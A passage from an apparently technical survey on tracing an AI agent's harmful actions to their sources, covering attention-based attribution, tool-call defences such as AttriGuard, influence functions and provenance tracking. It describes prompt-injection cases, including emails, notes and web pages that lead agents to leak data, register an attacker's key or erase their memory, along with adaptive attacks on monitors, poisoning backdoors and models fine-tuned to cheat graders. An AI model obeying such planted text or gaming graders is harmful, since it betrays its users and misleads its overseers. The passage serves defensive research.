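An attention weight determines only a token's share of the mixture, so a large weight does not always mean a large influence. If the vector that the token supplies is close to zero, or later layers cancel it, the output hardly depends on it. Tokens can also influence the output indirectly. For example, a model may gather the meaning of a sentence at its full stop and then attend to the full stop. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recounts earlier experiments in which researchers could often change attention weights substantially without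 changing a model's output. In the ContextCite tests, average attention predicted the effects of deletion almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues respond by learning which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source while the model writes the output. To find the coefficients $\theta$, they take 2,000 examples, make 32 random deletions in each, and choose the coefficients whose scores best predict the results. This takes 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of one run. On both quality measures, AT2 came close to a surrogate fitted separately to each example, including on Phi-3.5-mini,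 where average attention again did badly.

AT2 therefore learns from the effects of deleting sources, and it uses attention to estimate those effects with little compute. Like ContextCite, it adds up scores, so it cannot represent the difference between two sources that are each enough to produce the output and two that must work together.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness: repeated instructions split the attention between them. They prove an upper limit on the weight that any of $m$ similar tokens can receive, which is $1/m$ when the tokens have identical vectors. Ten copies of a planted line could each look unimportant, much as fifty copies each get a tiny Shapley value. AttnTrace therefore measures attention within 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If there are five copies, a sample contains two on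 average, so fewer copies split the attention. Within a passage, AttnTrace counts only the five tokens that receive the most attention, because the weights on the rest are mostly noise.

AttnTrace's tests use the same data as TracLLM's, so the results are directly comparable. The first two columns give results for the planted instructions in MuSiQue, a collection of questions about Wikipedia text. The last two give results for HotpotQA, a similar collection, into which an attacker has inserted five passages with false information.

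| Method | MuSiQue: share of choices that were planted | MuSiQue: seconds | HotpotQA: share of choices that were planted | HotpotQA: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one passage | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 72% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| Average attention | 77% | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| AT2 | 87% | 3 | 66% | 2 |
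| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

AT2 did worse than plain average attention on HotpotQA, possibly because the attention heads that matter vary from task to task. AttnTrace was the most accurate on both and took about a twentieth of TracLLM's running time.

Companies don't release the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B to trace these models' outputs. The scores therefore describe what Llama attends to when it reads another model's answer. They would be weak evidence about GPT-5 on their own, but the deletion test supports them. With three planted instructions, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 60% of cases, and deleting the five passages that Llama had picked reduced this to zero. This shows that the five passages together included what the attack needed, but not that each of them mattered, and about a third of them contained no planted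 text.

In a more realistic trial, GPT-4o-mini wrote an enthusiastic review of a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first.

Circuit tracing goes further inside the network. Researchers break each layer's activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as an email address or a request. They estimate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the features in later layers, and follow the strongest links back from the token the model chose to tokens in the context. To check a link, they suppress a feature and see whether the output changes. For the copy line, when E and N are both present, deleting sources shows only that either source would be enough, whereas a trace might in principle show that the address came from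 E in the actual run. Some attention heads specialise in copying text from the context, so where such a head was attending would also be evidence of which source was used. However, a trace usually explains only part of the network's activity, and it requires full access to the model.

### Testing an action before it runs

An agent adds a practical problem, because someone may want the attribution before the email goes out. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe a defence that checks each tool call as the agent proposes it. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$ as

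$$\log P(c \mid H) - \log P(c \mid H^{(0)}),$$

where $H$ is the actual history and $H^{(0)}$ is a version in which the tool results still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. This resembles the top-$k$ drop, with a rewritten text in place of a deletion.

Providers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison using only outputs. A second language model rewrites the tool results, turning structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports. For example, a command to send a document becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send it. The agent then repeats the current step with the rewritten results and its earlier actions unchanged. If the agent makes the proposed tool call again, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent calls the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the proposed call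 still fits the user's task. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 882 attacks from AgentDojo, using four models from 2024 and 2025. Without AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the attacker's task in an average of 17% of cases across four kinds of attack, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 15%. With AttriGuard, both figures were zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that the agent completed rose with AttriGuard from 58% to 67% for Gemini and fell from 60% to 54% for Llama. Tasks took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

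Most of Llama's loss came from travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. The agent varies from run to run over such long sequences, so a legitimate call may be missing from the second run by chance. A placebo run on the original tool results, like the one in *ReplayRCA*, would show how often this happens, but it would require more computation.

AttriGuard handles the overdetermined copy line better than methods that delete one source at a time, because it weakens all the tool results at once. If both planted lines had arrived in emails, it would weaken both, and neither would keep the address in place. However, the result would not show which line was responsible. In the running example, N is a stored note that the memory software placed in the context before the first tool call. If the defence rewrites only tool results, it leaves N unchanged, and the copy line still appears.

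The agent's own words can cause a similar failure. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions, including its written reasoning, unchanged so that the two runs stay comparable. If the assistant wrote the outside address into a plan at step 2, the plan is still there when AttriGuard tests the email at step 9, and the address may reappear because of the plan. ContextCite has the same limitation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source of the birth year has little effect on the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. In the email example, an investigator would have to score the plan as a source and then trace the plan to its own sources. AT2 can do the first step, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to trace a model's final answer to sentences in its reasoning.

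*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to select the parts of an agent's context that a monitor reads. When the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher slides a small window over the context and finds the passages that the action's tokens attend to most. It keeps some text on either side to avoid cutting an instruction in half, then passes several of these extracts to a second language model, the monitor. The monitor applies a list of written rules about what counts as an injection and gives a short reason for its verdict. Finding the extracts takes only one pass through the attention model.

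On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rates of two kinds of attack from 22% each to 1% and 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents that use tools, attack success fell from 24% to 4% and from 28% to 1%. On WASP, which tests agents that browse the web, it fell from 31% to 2%. The extracts help most with long documents. In tests on government reports with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a direct attack succeeded 86% of the time both without a defence and with PromptGuard, a detector that reads the entire text. With AgentWatcher, it succeeded 6% of the time.

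An example from Wang and colleagues shows how such a monitor differs from an attribution method. A user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the context contains a planted order to transfer money to a stranger. The agent's proposed action is a harmless call to look up a date. The monitor's output describes the action as neutral but still reports an injection, because the context contains the order. This is the right result for a defence, but it doesn't show an investigator what caused the call, since the planted order may have had no effect on the date lookup.

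### What each method needs and what it counts as correct

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it scores | Main standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a given output | 32 extra runs | Sentences | Predicts the effects of deletions |
| TracLLM | Probabilities, or outputs alone with a measure of text similarity | Six to eleven minutes for long documents | Passages of 100 words | Finds planted text |
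| AT2 | Attention weights | 64,000 runs once, then less than one run | Tokens or sentences | Predicts the effects of deletions |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights, possibly from another model | 19 to 44 seconds for long documents | Passages of 100 words | Finds planted text |
| AttriGuard | Outputs alone | About three times the normal running time | A tool call, against all tool results together | Stops attacks and preserves useful work |
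| AgentWatcher | Attention weights, possibly from another model | One extra pass and a monitor's verdict | Extracts from the context | Stops attacks and preserves useful work |

The standards in the last column can conflict. A test that rewards finding planted text penalises a method that correctly reports that the model ignored it, as happened with the Tupper Lake article. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem in the TracLLM and AttnTrace tests by using cases in which the output contains the attacker's wrong answer, which the model would probably not have given without the planted text. When the context contains five copies of an instruction, these tests count all five as responsible by definition, which agrees with the definition of an actual cause but not with the but-for test.

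Predicting the effect of deletions is the most relevant of these standards for investigating an incident, because it concerns what would have happened if part of the context had been missing. AttriGuard and AgentWatcher could stop every attack without ever identifying the source of one. AttriGuard's tests also exclude attacks that only change the agent's written answer, and cases in which the user has handed the decision to untrusted text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that a stranger can edit. In those delegated cases, the text is supposed to control the action, so a causal test can't distinguish an attack from the agent doing what the user asked.

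### Damaged contexts, missing thresholds and attackers who adapt

Deleting half the sentences at random produces text that nobody would write, and it can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. An agent's history is even easier to damage, since a deletion may leave a call to the mail tool without its reply. With 40 sources, a random deletion removes about 20, so the scores mostly describe contexts very different from the one in the incident.

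One remedy is to give more weight to deletions that remove little or almost everything, as a standard method for estimating Shapley values does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this, but equal weights identified influential sentences better, especially with few runs. Their result comes from question answering and summaries, where most sentences are irrelevant and can be deleted without harm. For agents, rewriting a source, as AttriGuard does, keeps the history intact, but the result depends on what the rewriting model classifies as a command. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the lightest rewriting, which only turned structured data into sentences, let 12% of attacks through.

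A ranking also has no natural cut-off. TracLLM and AttnTrace return five passages by default, whether the attacker planted five, one or none. When Wang and colleagues inserted a single instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the passages with planted text, but only 24% of the passages it named contained any. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted how many sentences matter in a typical context by treating a sentence as relevant if deleting it changes the output's probability by at least a factor of two. Under overdetermination, this threshold would exclude both planted lines. TracLLM's repeated search has a better stopping rule because it continues until the output changes. With ten planted instructions, it stopped after about two searches on average, and 93% of the passages it named contained planted text. An investigator could then put the deleted passages back one at a time to narrow the list to those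 that can restore the action.

Attackers who know about a method will try to evade it. Wang and colleagues argue that TracLLM is hard to evade because a planted text scores higher the more effectively it works. That holds for a text that works alone, but under most of these methods, repeating the text lowers the score of each copy. To test AttnTrace, they used a program to search for planted texts that would succeed while attracting little attention. These texts produced the attacker's answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace ranked every successful one first. They also scattered four fragments of an instruction through a document. AttnTrace's top five passages then included 77% to 87% of the planted ones, and its top ten included 88% to 98%.

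In tests by He and colleagues, attackers had full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. They succeeded on 7% of the tasks with Gemini and 10% with Llama, and raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase their success. They succeeded on 82% against MELON, a detector that had stopped every ordinary attack on the same tasks with Gemini. A method that stops every attack in a fixed set can still miss attacks designed against it. A low score for a source is therefore not proof that the source was harmless, particularly if other sources in the context repeat its content.

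## Influence functions and the difference between training data and context

An investigator who deletes sources or reads attention weights doesn't examine how the model was trained. But the model learned in training how to react to what it reads, and sometimes the training is at fault. If someone slipped bad examples into the training data, the assistant might leak a summary after reading an email that contains no instructions.

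Training-data attribution estimates how training examples affected a model's behaviour through its weights. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how that behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

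### The formula

Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over $n$ examples small. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with those weights predicts the example $z$. Now add a small extra share of one example's loss, $\varepsilon L(z, \theta)$, to the average. The best weights $\hat\theta$ shift a little, and so does any behaviour $\phi$ that depends on them, such as the log-probability of the copy line in a given context. The influence of $z$ on $\phi$ is the rate of that change:

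$$\left.\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ lists how the example's loss would change with each weight. Counting the example more moves the weights in the direction that lowers its loss, hence the minus sign. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$ in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move far in directions where the loss rises slowly and only slightly where it rises quickly. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

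Removing an example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts that weight's value for every number, and the loss is half the squared error. After training on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the weight is their mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. If the behaviour of interest is the prediction itself, the influence is 6. The formula estimates that deleting the 10 changes the prediction by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean actually falls to 2.5, a change of −1.5. With a thousand numbers, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

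The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. This holds for simple models. Koh and Liang tested a classifier of handwritten digits by deleting each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retraining, and the predicted effects closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks usually violate this assumption. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the standard fixes also change what the formula estimates, so the result may no longer approximate the effect of a deletion.

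The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since it has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ weights. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by calculating its product with a vector directly. Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using an approximation called EK-FAC that builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's group read the highest-ranked examples and found that they tended to share surface features with the output more than meaning, although larger models showed more abstract connections.

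### Accuracy and cost

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples that influence functions rank highest are the ones a model learned from. They trained small language models on a full text collection and again without the sentences that showed a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or two names that belong to one fact. When only the model trained on the full collection learned the property, they knew it had learned it from the removed sentences. They then ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported a correct test sentence than an incorrect one.

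With the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property for phrases like "there are few". The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, when a model trained on Wikipedia had learned a fact about Paris and France, the top sentences often mentioned only one of the two.

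*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) achieves much better accuracy by dropping the assumption that training reached a minimum. It works backwards through every step of the actual training run to calculate exactly how a small change in an example's weight would have affected the final model. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a small open model, and retrained it. MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. MAGIC becomes less accurate as the deletions get larger, and it requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data.

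The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as the training run and must be repeated for each output. That could be practical for one suspicious email from a model with a small fine-tuning set. Checking an attribution by retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for this check.

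MAGIC also suits an incident better because it makes predictions about the specific model involved. Training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Most methods predict how such models would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random choices fixed and predict how the specific model that sent the email would have behaved with different training data.

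Training data can also overdetermine a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If an attacker plants more documents than needed, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that evaluates one example at a time may score each near zero.

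Bad training examples are harder to trace when they closely resemble good ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which were poisoned but otherwise very similar to the rest. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly at identifying the poisoned examples, while one based on the model's internal representations identified them almost perfectly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that because methods disagree, a company could try several and report whichever clears it. An auditor should ask which methods the company ran, including any it didn't report.

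### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated the effect of deleting training data by training 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures. For each test picture, they fitted the same kind of straight-line formula as ContextCite's, with a switch for each training picture instead of each sentence, to predict how confidently a classifier recognises the test picture. For new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of actually training classifiers on them. The formulas also showed that, for half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures was enough to make classifiers get the test picture wrong.

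Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that their way of fitting the scores closely matches that of datamodels, except that ContextCite flips a coin to decide whether to include each source, while a datamodel's random subsets always have the same size. So linear datamodels share ContextCite's inability to distinguish two sources that are each enough from two that must work together. The LDS, which they use to measure the quality of scores, also comes from work on training data.

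Leaving out a training picture takes far more computation than leaving out a sentence, because it requires training a new model rather than running a finished one once. At 17 seconds per classifier, training all 300,000 took about 60 days of computing on a single GPU, and the same procedure is impractical for a large language model. ContextCite's scores apply to one model and one context, whereas a datamodel describes all the models that a training procedure might produce.

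### Which incidents call for which method

Context attribution varies the input while keeping the weights fixed, and some versions need only the model's outputs. An influence function estimates how the model's output for the same input would differ if its weights were different, which requires the training data and the gradients.

An influence function cannot trace an ordinary injection to its source in the context. Someone with access to the training data could rank every example by its influence on the copy line, and the highest-ranked examples might include conversations in which a model carried out requests from emails. Those examples would help explain why the assistant obeys planted lines at all, but the ranking could not identify the supplier email E or the stored note N, because neither was in the training data.

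Suppose an attacker has tampered with the fine-tuning data so that the assistant copies in an outside address whenever an email mentions a certain product. This is a backdoor, and the product name is its trigger. Context attribution would correctly give the name a high score, since the leak would not have happened without it. But the name looks harmless, and a model without the backdoor would ignore it. The outside address is a better clue because it appears nowhere in the context. Unless the context contained it in disguised form, the model must have learned it in training.

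### Changing the model and the context in turn

A two-way test can separate these cases. Let $M$ be the model that acted and $M_0$ a comparison model, such as the same model before fine-tuning. Let $C$ be the actual context and $C_0$ a copy with a benign version of the suspect text. The investigator first runs $M_0$ on $C$ to change only the model, then runs $M$ on $C_0$ to change only the context.

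| $M_0$ reads $C$ | $M$ reads $C_0$ | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Does not leak | The text caused the leak and did not need the fine-tuning, as in an ordinary injection | Whether earlier training, which both models share, planted a response to this text |
| Does not leak | Does not leak | The leak needed both the fine-tuning and the text, as with a backdoor | Whether the fine-tuning planted a trigger or just made the model more obedient to instructions in emails |
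| Does not leak | Leaks | The fine-tuning mattered, and changing this text alone makes no difference | Whether another text in the context also contains the trigger |
| Leaks | Leaks | Neither change alone prevents the leak | Whether the fine-tuning and the text were each enough, or something else caused the leak |

Running $M_0$ on $C_0$ helps interpret the last row. If the leak disappears only when both the model and the context change, the fine-tuning and the text were each enough to cause it. If the leak persists even then, the cause is something that neither change affected, such as a second planted note or the original training.

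The choice of comparison model matters as much as the replacement text. A model that has not yet learned to use the mail tool will not leak anything, so comparing against it gives no evidence about a backdoor. A model fine-tuned on the same data without the suspect examples would be a better comparison, if the budget allows training one.

### A backdoor that needs clean data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report figures for all four combinations in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 970 examples. In a fifth of these, the model cheated the grader, for instance by defining a term with a string of keywords because the grader counted keywords. These examples had a system prompt stating that passing the grading script was the model's only goal. The rest were the original model's own answers under an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues then asked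 unrelated questions under each prompt and had another model judge how many answers were misaligned, meaning roughly at odds with human interests.

| | With the grading prompt | With the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Original model | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Changing either the model or the prompt brings the rate back to about 4%, so the increase depends on both. The prompt raises the rate by 11.2 points in the fine-tuned model and not at all in the original. Part of the increase may come from picking each model's worst stage of training, since even models fine-tuned only on clean examples reached 5.4% at their worst stage. Because the test measures rates, it can't settle the cause of any single misaligned answer, which might have occurred without the trigger.

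The replacement text can also hide part of the effect. A differently worded prompt that resembled the trigger but did not mention grading still produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, so an investigator who only rephrased the suspect text would underestimate its role.

Surprisingly, when all 970 training examples were poisoned, the rate under the grading prompt was only 6.7%. Clarke and colleagues found a starker version of this pattern with lists of numbers. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

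They suggest that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. Training favours the lists, which make up most of each example, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule that explanation out and leave the name. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the student picks up is

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

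Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. It does not explain another of their results, that enough poisoned examples can work without clean data.

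If an investigator fine-tuned a fresh model on the suspect lists alone to test whether they were sufficient, the model would produce no German, and the investigator might wrongly rule them out. Deleting the suspect lists from the full training set would reveal their role, but deleting the clean lists would also remove the behaviour, so under the but-for test the clean lists are as much a cause as the poisoned ones.

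Reading the examples would not help either, because the lists contain no German. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a method for cases where nobody can calculate influence scores. A language model compares each fine-tuning example with the harmful output and judges whether they share unsafe logic. This can work for insecure code, where the examples resemble the output, but a list of numbers does not resemble an answer in German.

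Few investigators could run the whole two-way test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A regulator who sees only outputs can't tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat even the provider's influence scores as indicators, not proof, because the scores are approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The firm could change the context without the provider's help, but to change the model it would need a suitable comparison version, which the provider may not have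 kept.

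## Following a source through tool calls, rewriting and memory

An agent produces many outputs in a run, and each can become part of the context for the next. Last week the office assistant read a web page and saved note N. Today N is in the context when the assistant copies an outside address on an email. Removing N and rerunning the last step may show whether N mattered, but not that N came from a web page or that other notes came from the same page. An investigator needs a record that connects the steps to see that.

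### Events, artifacts and the links between them

An execution graph is such a record. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues base their graph on PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV distinguishes entities, such as a document, from activities, such as the editing that produced it. For an agent, the entities include prompts, tool results, stored notes and the arguments of a call, while the activities include tool calls, memory reads and steps of reasoning. Wang and colleagues classify an item as an entity if it has content that can be compared with other content, and as an activity if it has an actor and a time at which it happened. A log often puts a tool call and its result on one line, but the graph splits them into two nodes.

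PROV has three basic kinds of edge: an activity uses an entity, an activity generates an entity, and one entity derives from another. The survey adds six more, some of which record influence or support. The "uses" edge alone is too broad for tracing a decision. When the assistant writes its email, it uses the user's request U, the note N, the supplier email E and the directory entry D, because all four are in its context.

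| Edge | Example from the office assistant | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The step that writes the email reads U, N, E and D | Read it from the log |
| Generate | The call to the mail tool returns E | Read it from the log |
| Derive | The body of the email summarises E | Compare the two texts |
| Depend on | The copy line depends on U | Replay the step without U, or infer it some other way |
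| Support | D confirms the manager's address | Judge whether the content of D justifies the choice |

More detailed logging therefore can't reveal dependence. The survey also doesn't draw an edge between two steps just because one followed the other. It labels each edge by whether the software recorded it during the run, someone inferred it later, or the agent reported it. The agent's reports are the weakest of the three. If the assistant writes that it is copying in an archive because the supplier asked, the log proves that it wrote this, but not that it acted because of the supplier's email.

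### The source of each argument

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, record provenance separately for each argument of a tool call. They write a run as the user's prompt $u$ followed by tool calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Each argument of the call $c_i$ then has four parts:

$$(a_k,\ v_k,\ s_k,\ d_k), \qquad s_k \subseteq \{u, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}\}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the argument's name, $v_k$ its value and $s_k$ the set of sources that supplied the value. The last part, $d_k$, states whether the agent copied the value verbatim, derived it from the sources or generated it. For the assistant's email, the record might look like this:

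| Argument | Sources | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Directory call | Verbatim |
| Copy line | Mail call | Verbatim |
| Body | Mail call | Derived |

D no longer appears in the provenance of the copy line, though it would appear in a graph that has only use edges. N doesn't appear either, because the source set can contain only the user's prompt and earlier tool calls, and the memory software put N into the context before the first tool call. N could appear only if the assistant had fetched it with a tool.

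Agent-Sentry uses these records to decide whether to block an action. In one set of tasks, some users want to email Lily White, while in other runs an attacker tries to make the agent email her. A list of permitted addresses would either let the attack through or block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry also considers where the address came from, and refers doubtful cases to a language model that compares the action with the user's request. In tests on 5,380 recorded runs, it blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs.

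It allowed only 69% of harmless runs on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. That rose to 87% when hand-written rules replaced the trained classifier. Users in those tasks often tell the agent to take an account number or a recipient from a file, so harmless and malicious runs can have the same provenance.

The records also come from the agent itself. Agent-Sentry adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool, where the agent must state its sources. It removes these fields before the tool runs. An agent under an attacker's influence may fill them in incorrectly. Sequeira and Iqbal catch some errors by searching the text. For example, the program detects when the agent attributes an address to the user but the address appears word for word in an email. The program has no comparable check for values that the agent marks as derived or generated.

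Agent-Sentry argues that an injected action always leaves a trace, because at least one of its argument values must have come from an untrusted tool, but some injected actions have no arguments. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction planted on a software download page that makes an agent register an attacker's access key and then clear its own working memory. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so no value in it can come from the page. Agent-Sentry also looks at the order of tool calls and might flag the attack that way, but its record of that call's arguments would be empty.

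### Labels that spread

Information-flow systems attach a taint label to data from an untrusted source and copy the label to anything computed from that data, so they don't rely on the agent's own account of its sources. FIDES, for example, labels an agent's data for confidentiality and integrity and checks the labels against fixed rules as the agent runs.

In an ordinary program, if $z = x + y$, then $z$ receives the labels of $x$ and $y$, and all other variables keep the labels they had. A language model has no such formula, so the only safe rule is

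$$\text{labels}(\text{output}) = \bigcup_{s\,\in\,\text{context}} \text{labels}(s).$$

Once the mail tool has returned E, everything the assistant writes carries E's label, even the manager's address, which came from the directory. A rule against untrusted recipients would block the legitimate email as well as the leak. For an investigator, the labels amount to a list of everything the assistant had read by that point, which includes every source that mattered but rarely narrows the search.

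One remedy is to pass on only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced the output. Cai and colleagues mention a method of this kind. It makes the labels more informative, but they are only as reliable as the estimate of influence.

Another approach is to have an isolated model do the reading. CaMeL, as Sequeira and Iqbal describe it, works out the expected steps from the user's request and divides the work between a privileged planner and a quarantined model. In the office example, the planner would write a plan to fetch the supplier emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, look up the manager and send the result. It would pass the summary on without reading it. E's label would then cover only the body of the email. The plan has no copy line, and nothing in E could add one.

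This works only if the planner reads no untrusted content. If the memory software places N in the planner's context, N can cause the planner to add a copy line to the plan, and N's label applies to every step.

Isolation also limits what an agent can do, since an agent that plans before reading can't adjust its plan to what it reads. When Sequeira and Iqbal ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it stopped 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31% of harmless tasks. Each run took about 27 seconds, compared with 4 for Agent-Sentry.

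### Rules on provenance polynomials

Exact provenance is available again when an agent's data passes through a database query, because the query's operators have known definitions. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses provenance polynomials to enforce rules on such queries. In the main example, an agent prepares a tax return by copying receipts into a table of expenses. One rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt. Another allows no more than half the cost of a meal as a business expense. If a row breaks a rule, the database can drop the row or cancel the whole query.

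The rules apply to the separate products in a polynomial, called monomials. Suppose a total combines one row $t_1$ with two rows $s_1$ and $s_2$. Depending on how the database chooses to run the query, its provenance may take the form

$$t_1 s_1 + t_1 s_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_1(s_1 + s_2).$$

These are equal, but the first contains four variables and the second three, so a rule that counted variables could give different results for the same query. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same two monomials either way.

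The assistant's notes could be treated the same way. Suppose they are stored in a table with a column that is 1 for untrusted notes and 0 for trusted ones. The user typed note $n_1$, the assistant saved an identical note $n_2$ from a web page, and a query that merges duplicates returns one row with the provenance $n_1 + n_2$. A rule that the maximum of the column must be 0 rejects this row because one of its derivations is untrusted, while a rule that the minimum must be 0 accepts it because the other derivation is trusted. The first rule behaves like a taint label and the second gives the same answer as the trust reading of the polynomial, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between them.

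Recording full provenance can slow a query by anything from 20% to a factor of 10,000. Summers avoids this by rewriting the query so that the database calculates only the quantity the rule needs, such as the maximum, while it produces the answer. Across five database systems, the average slowdown was close to zero. In another test, Summers and GPT-5.2 each had to enforce rules about which status changes were allowed across 1,000 updates, 30% of them invalid. Neither made a mistake, but GPT-5.2 took about a hundred times as long.

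The guarantee covers single monotone queries, but doesn't yet extend to negation, recursion or an agent's whole run. In the tax example, the query calls a prediction function to estimate what share of each purchase was for business. The database can ensure that the estimate belongs to a real receipt and stays within the legal limit, but its provenance goes back only to the receipt and doesn't explain the estimate. In the office example, a rule could keep N out of any query result that software will paste into a prompt. If N gets into the prompt anyway, database provenance can't show what the assistant did with it.

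### Three routes from a source to an action

Tracing a source past that point means looking for its influence inside the agent's run. Cai and colleagues distinguish three ways a source can affect an action.

In the first, the source's content carries over even if the agent rewords it. Their example is a web page with a hidden request to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a research memo. The agent's memo then describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment without quoting the note.

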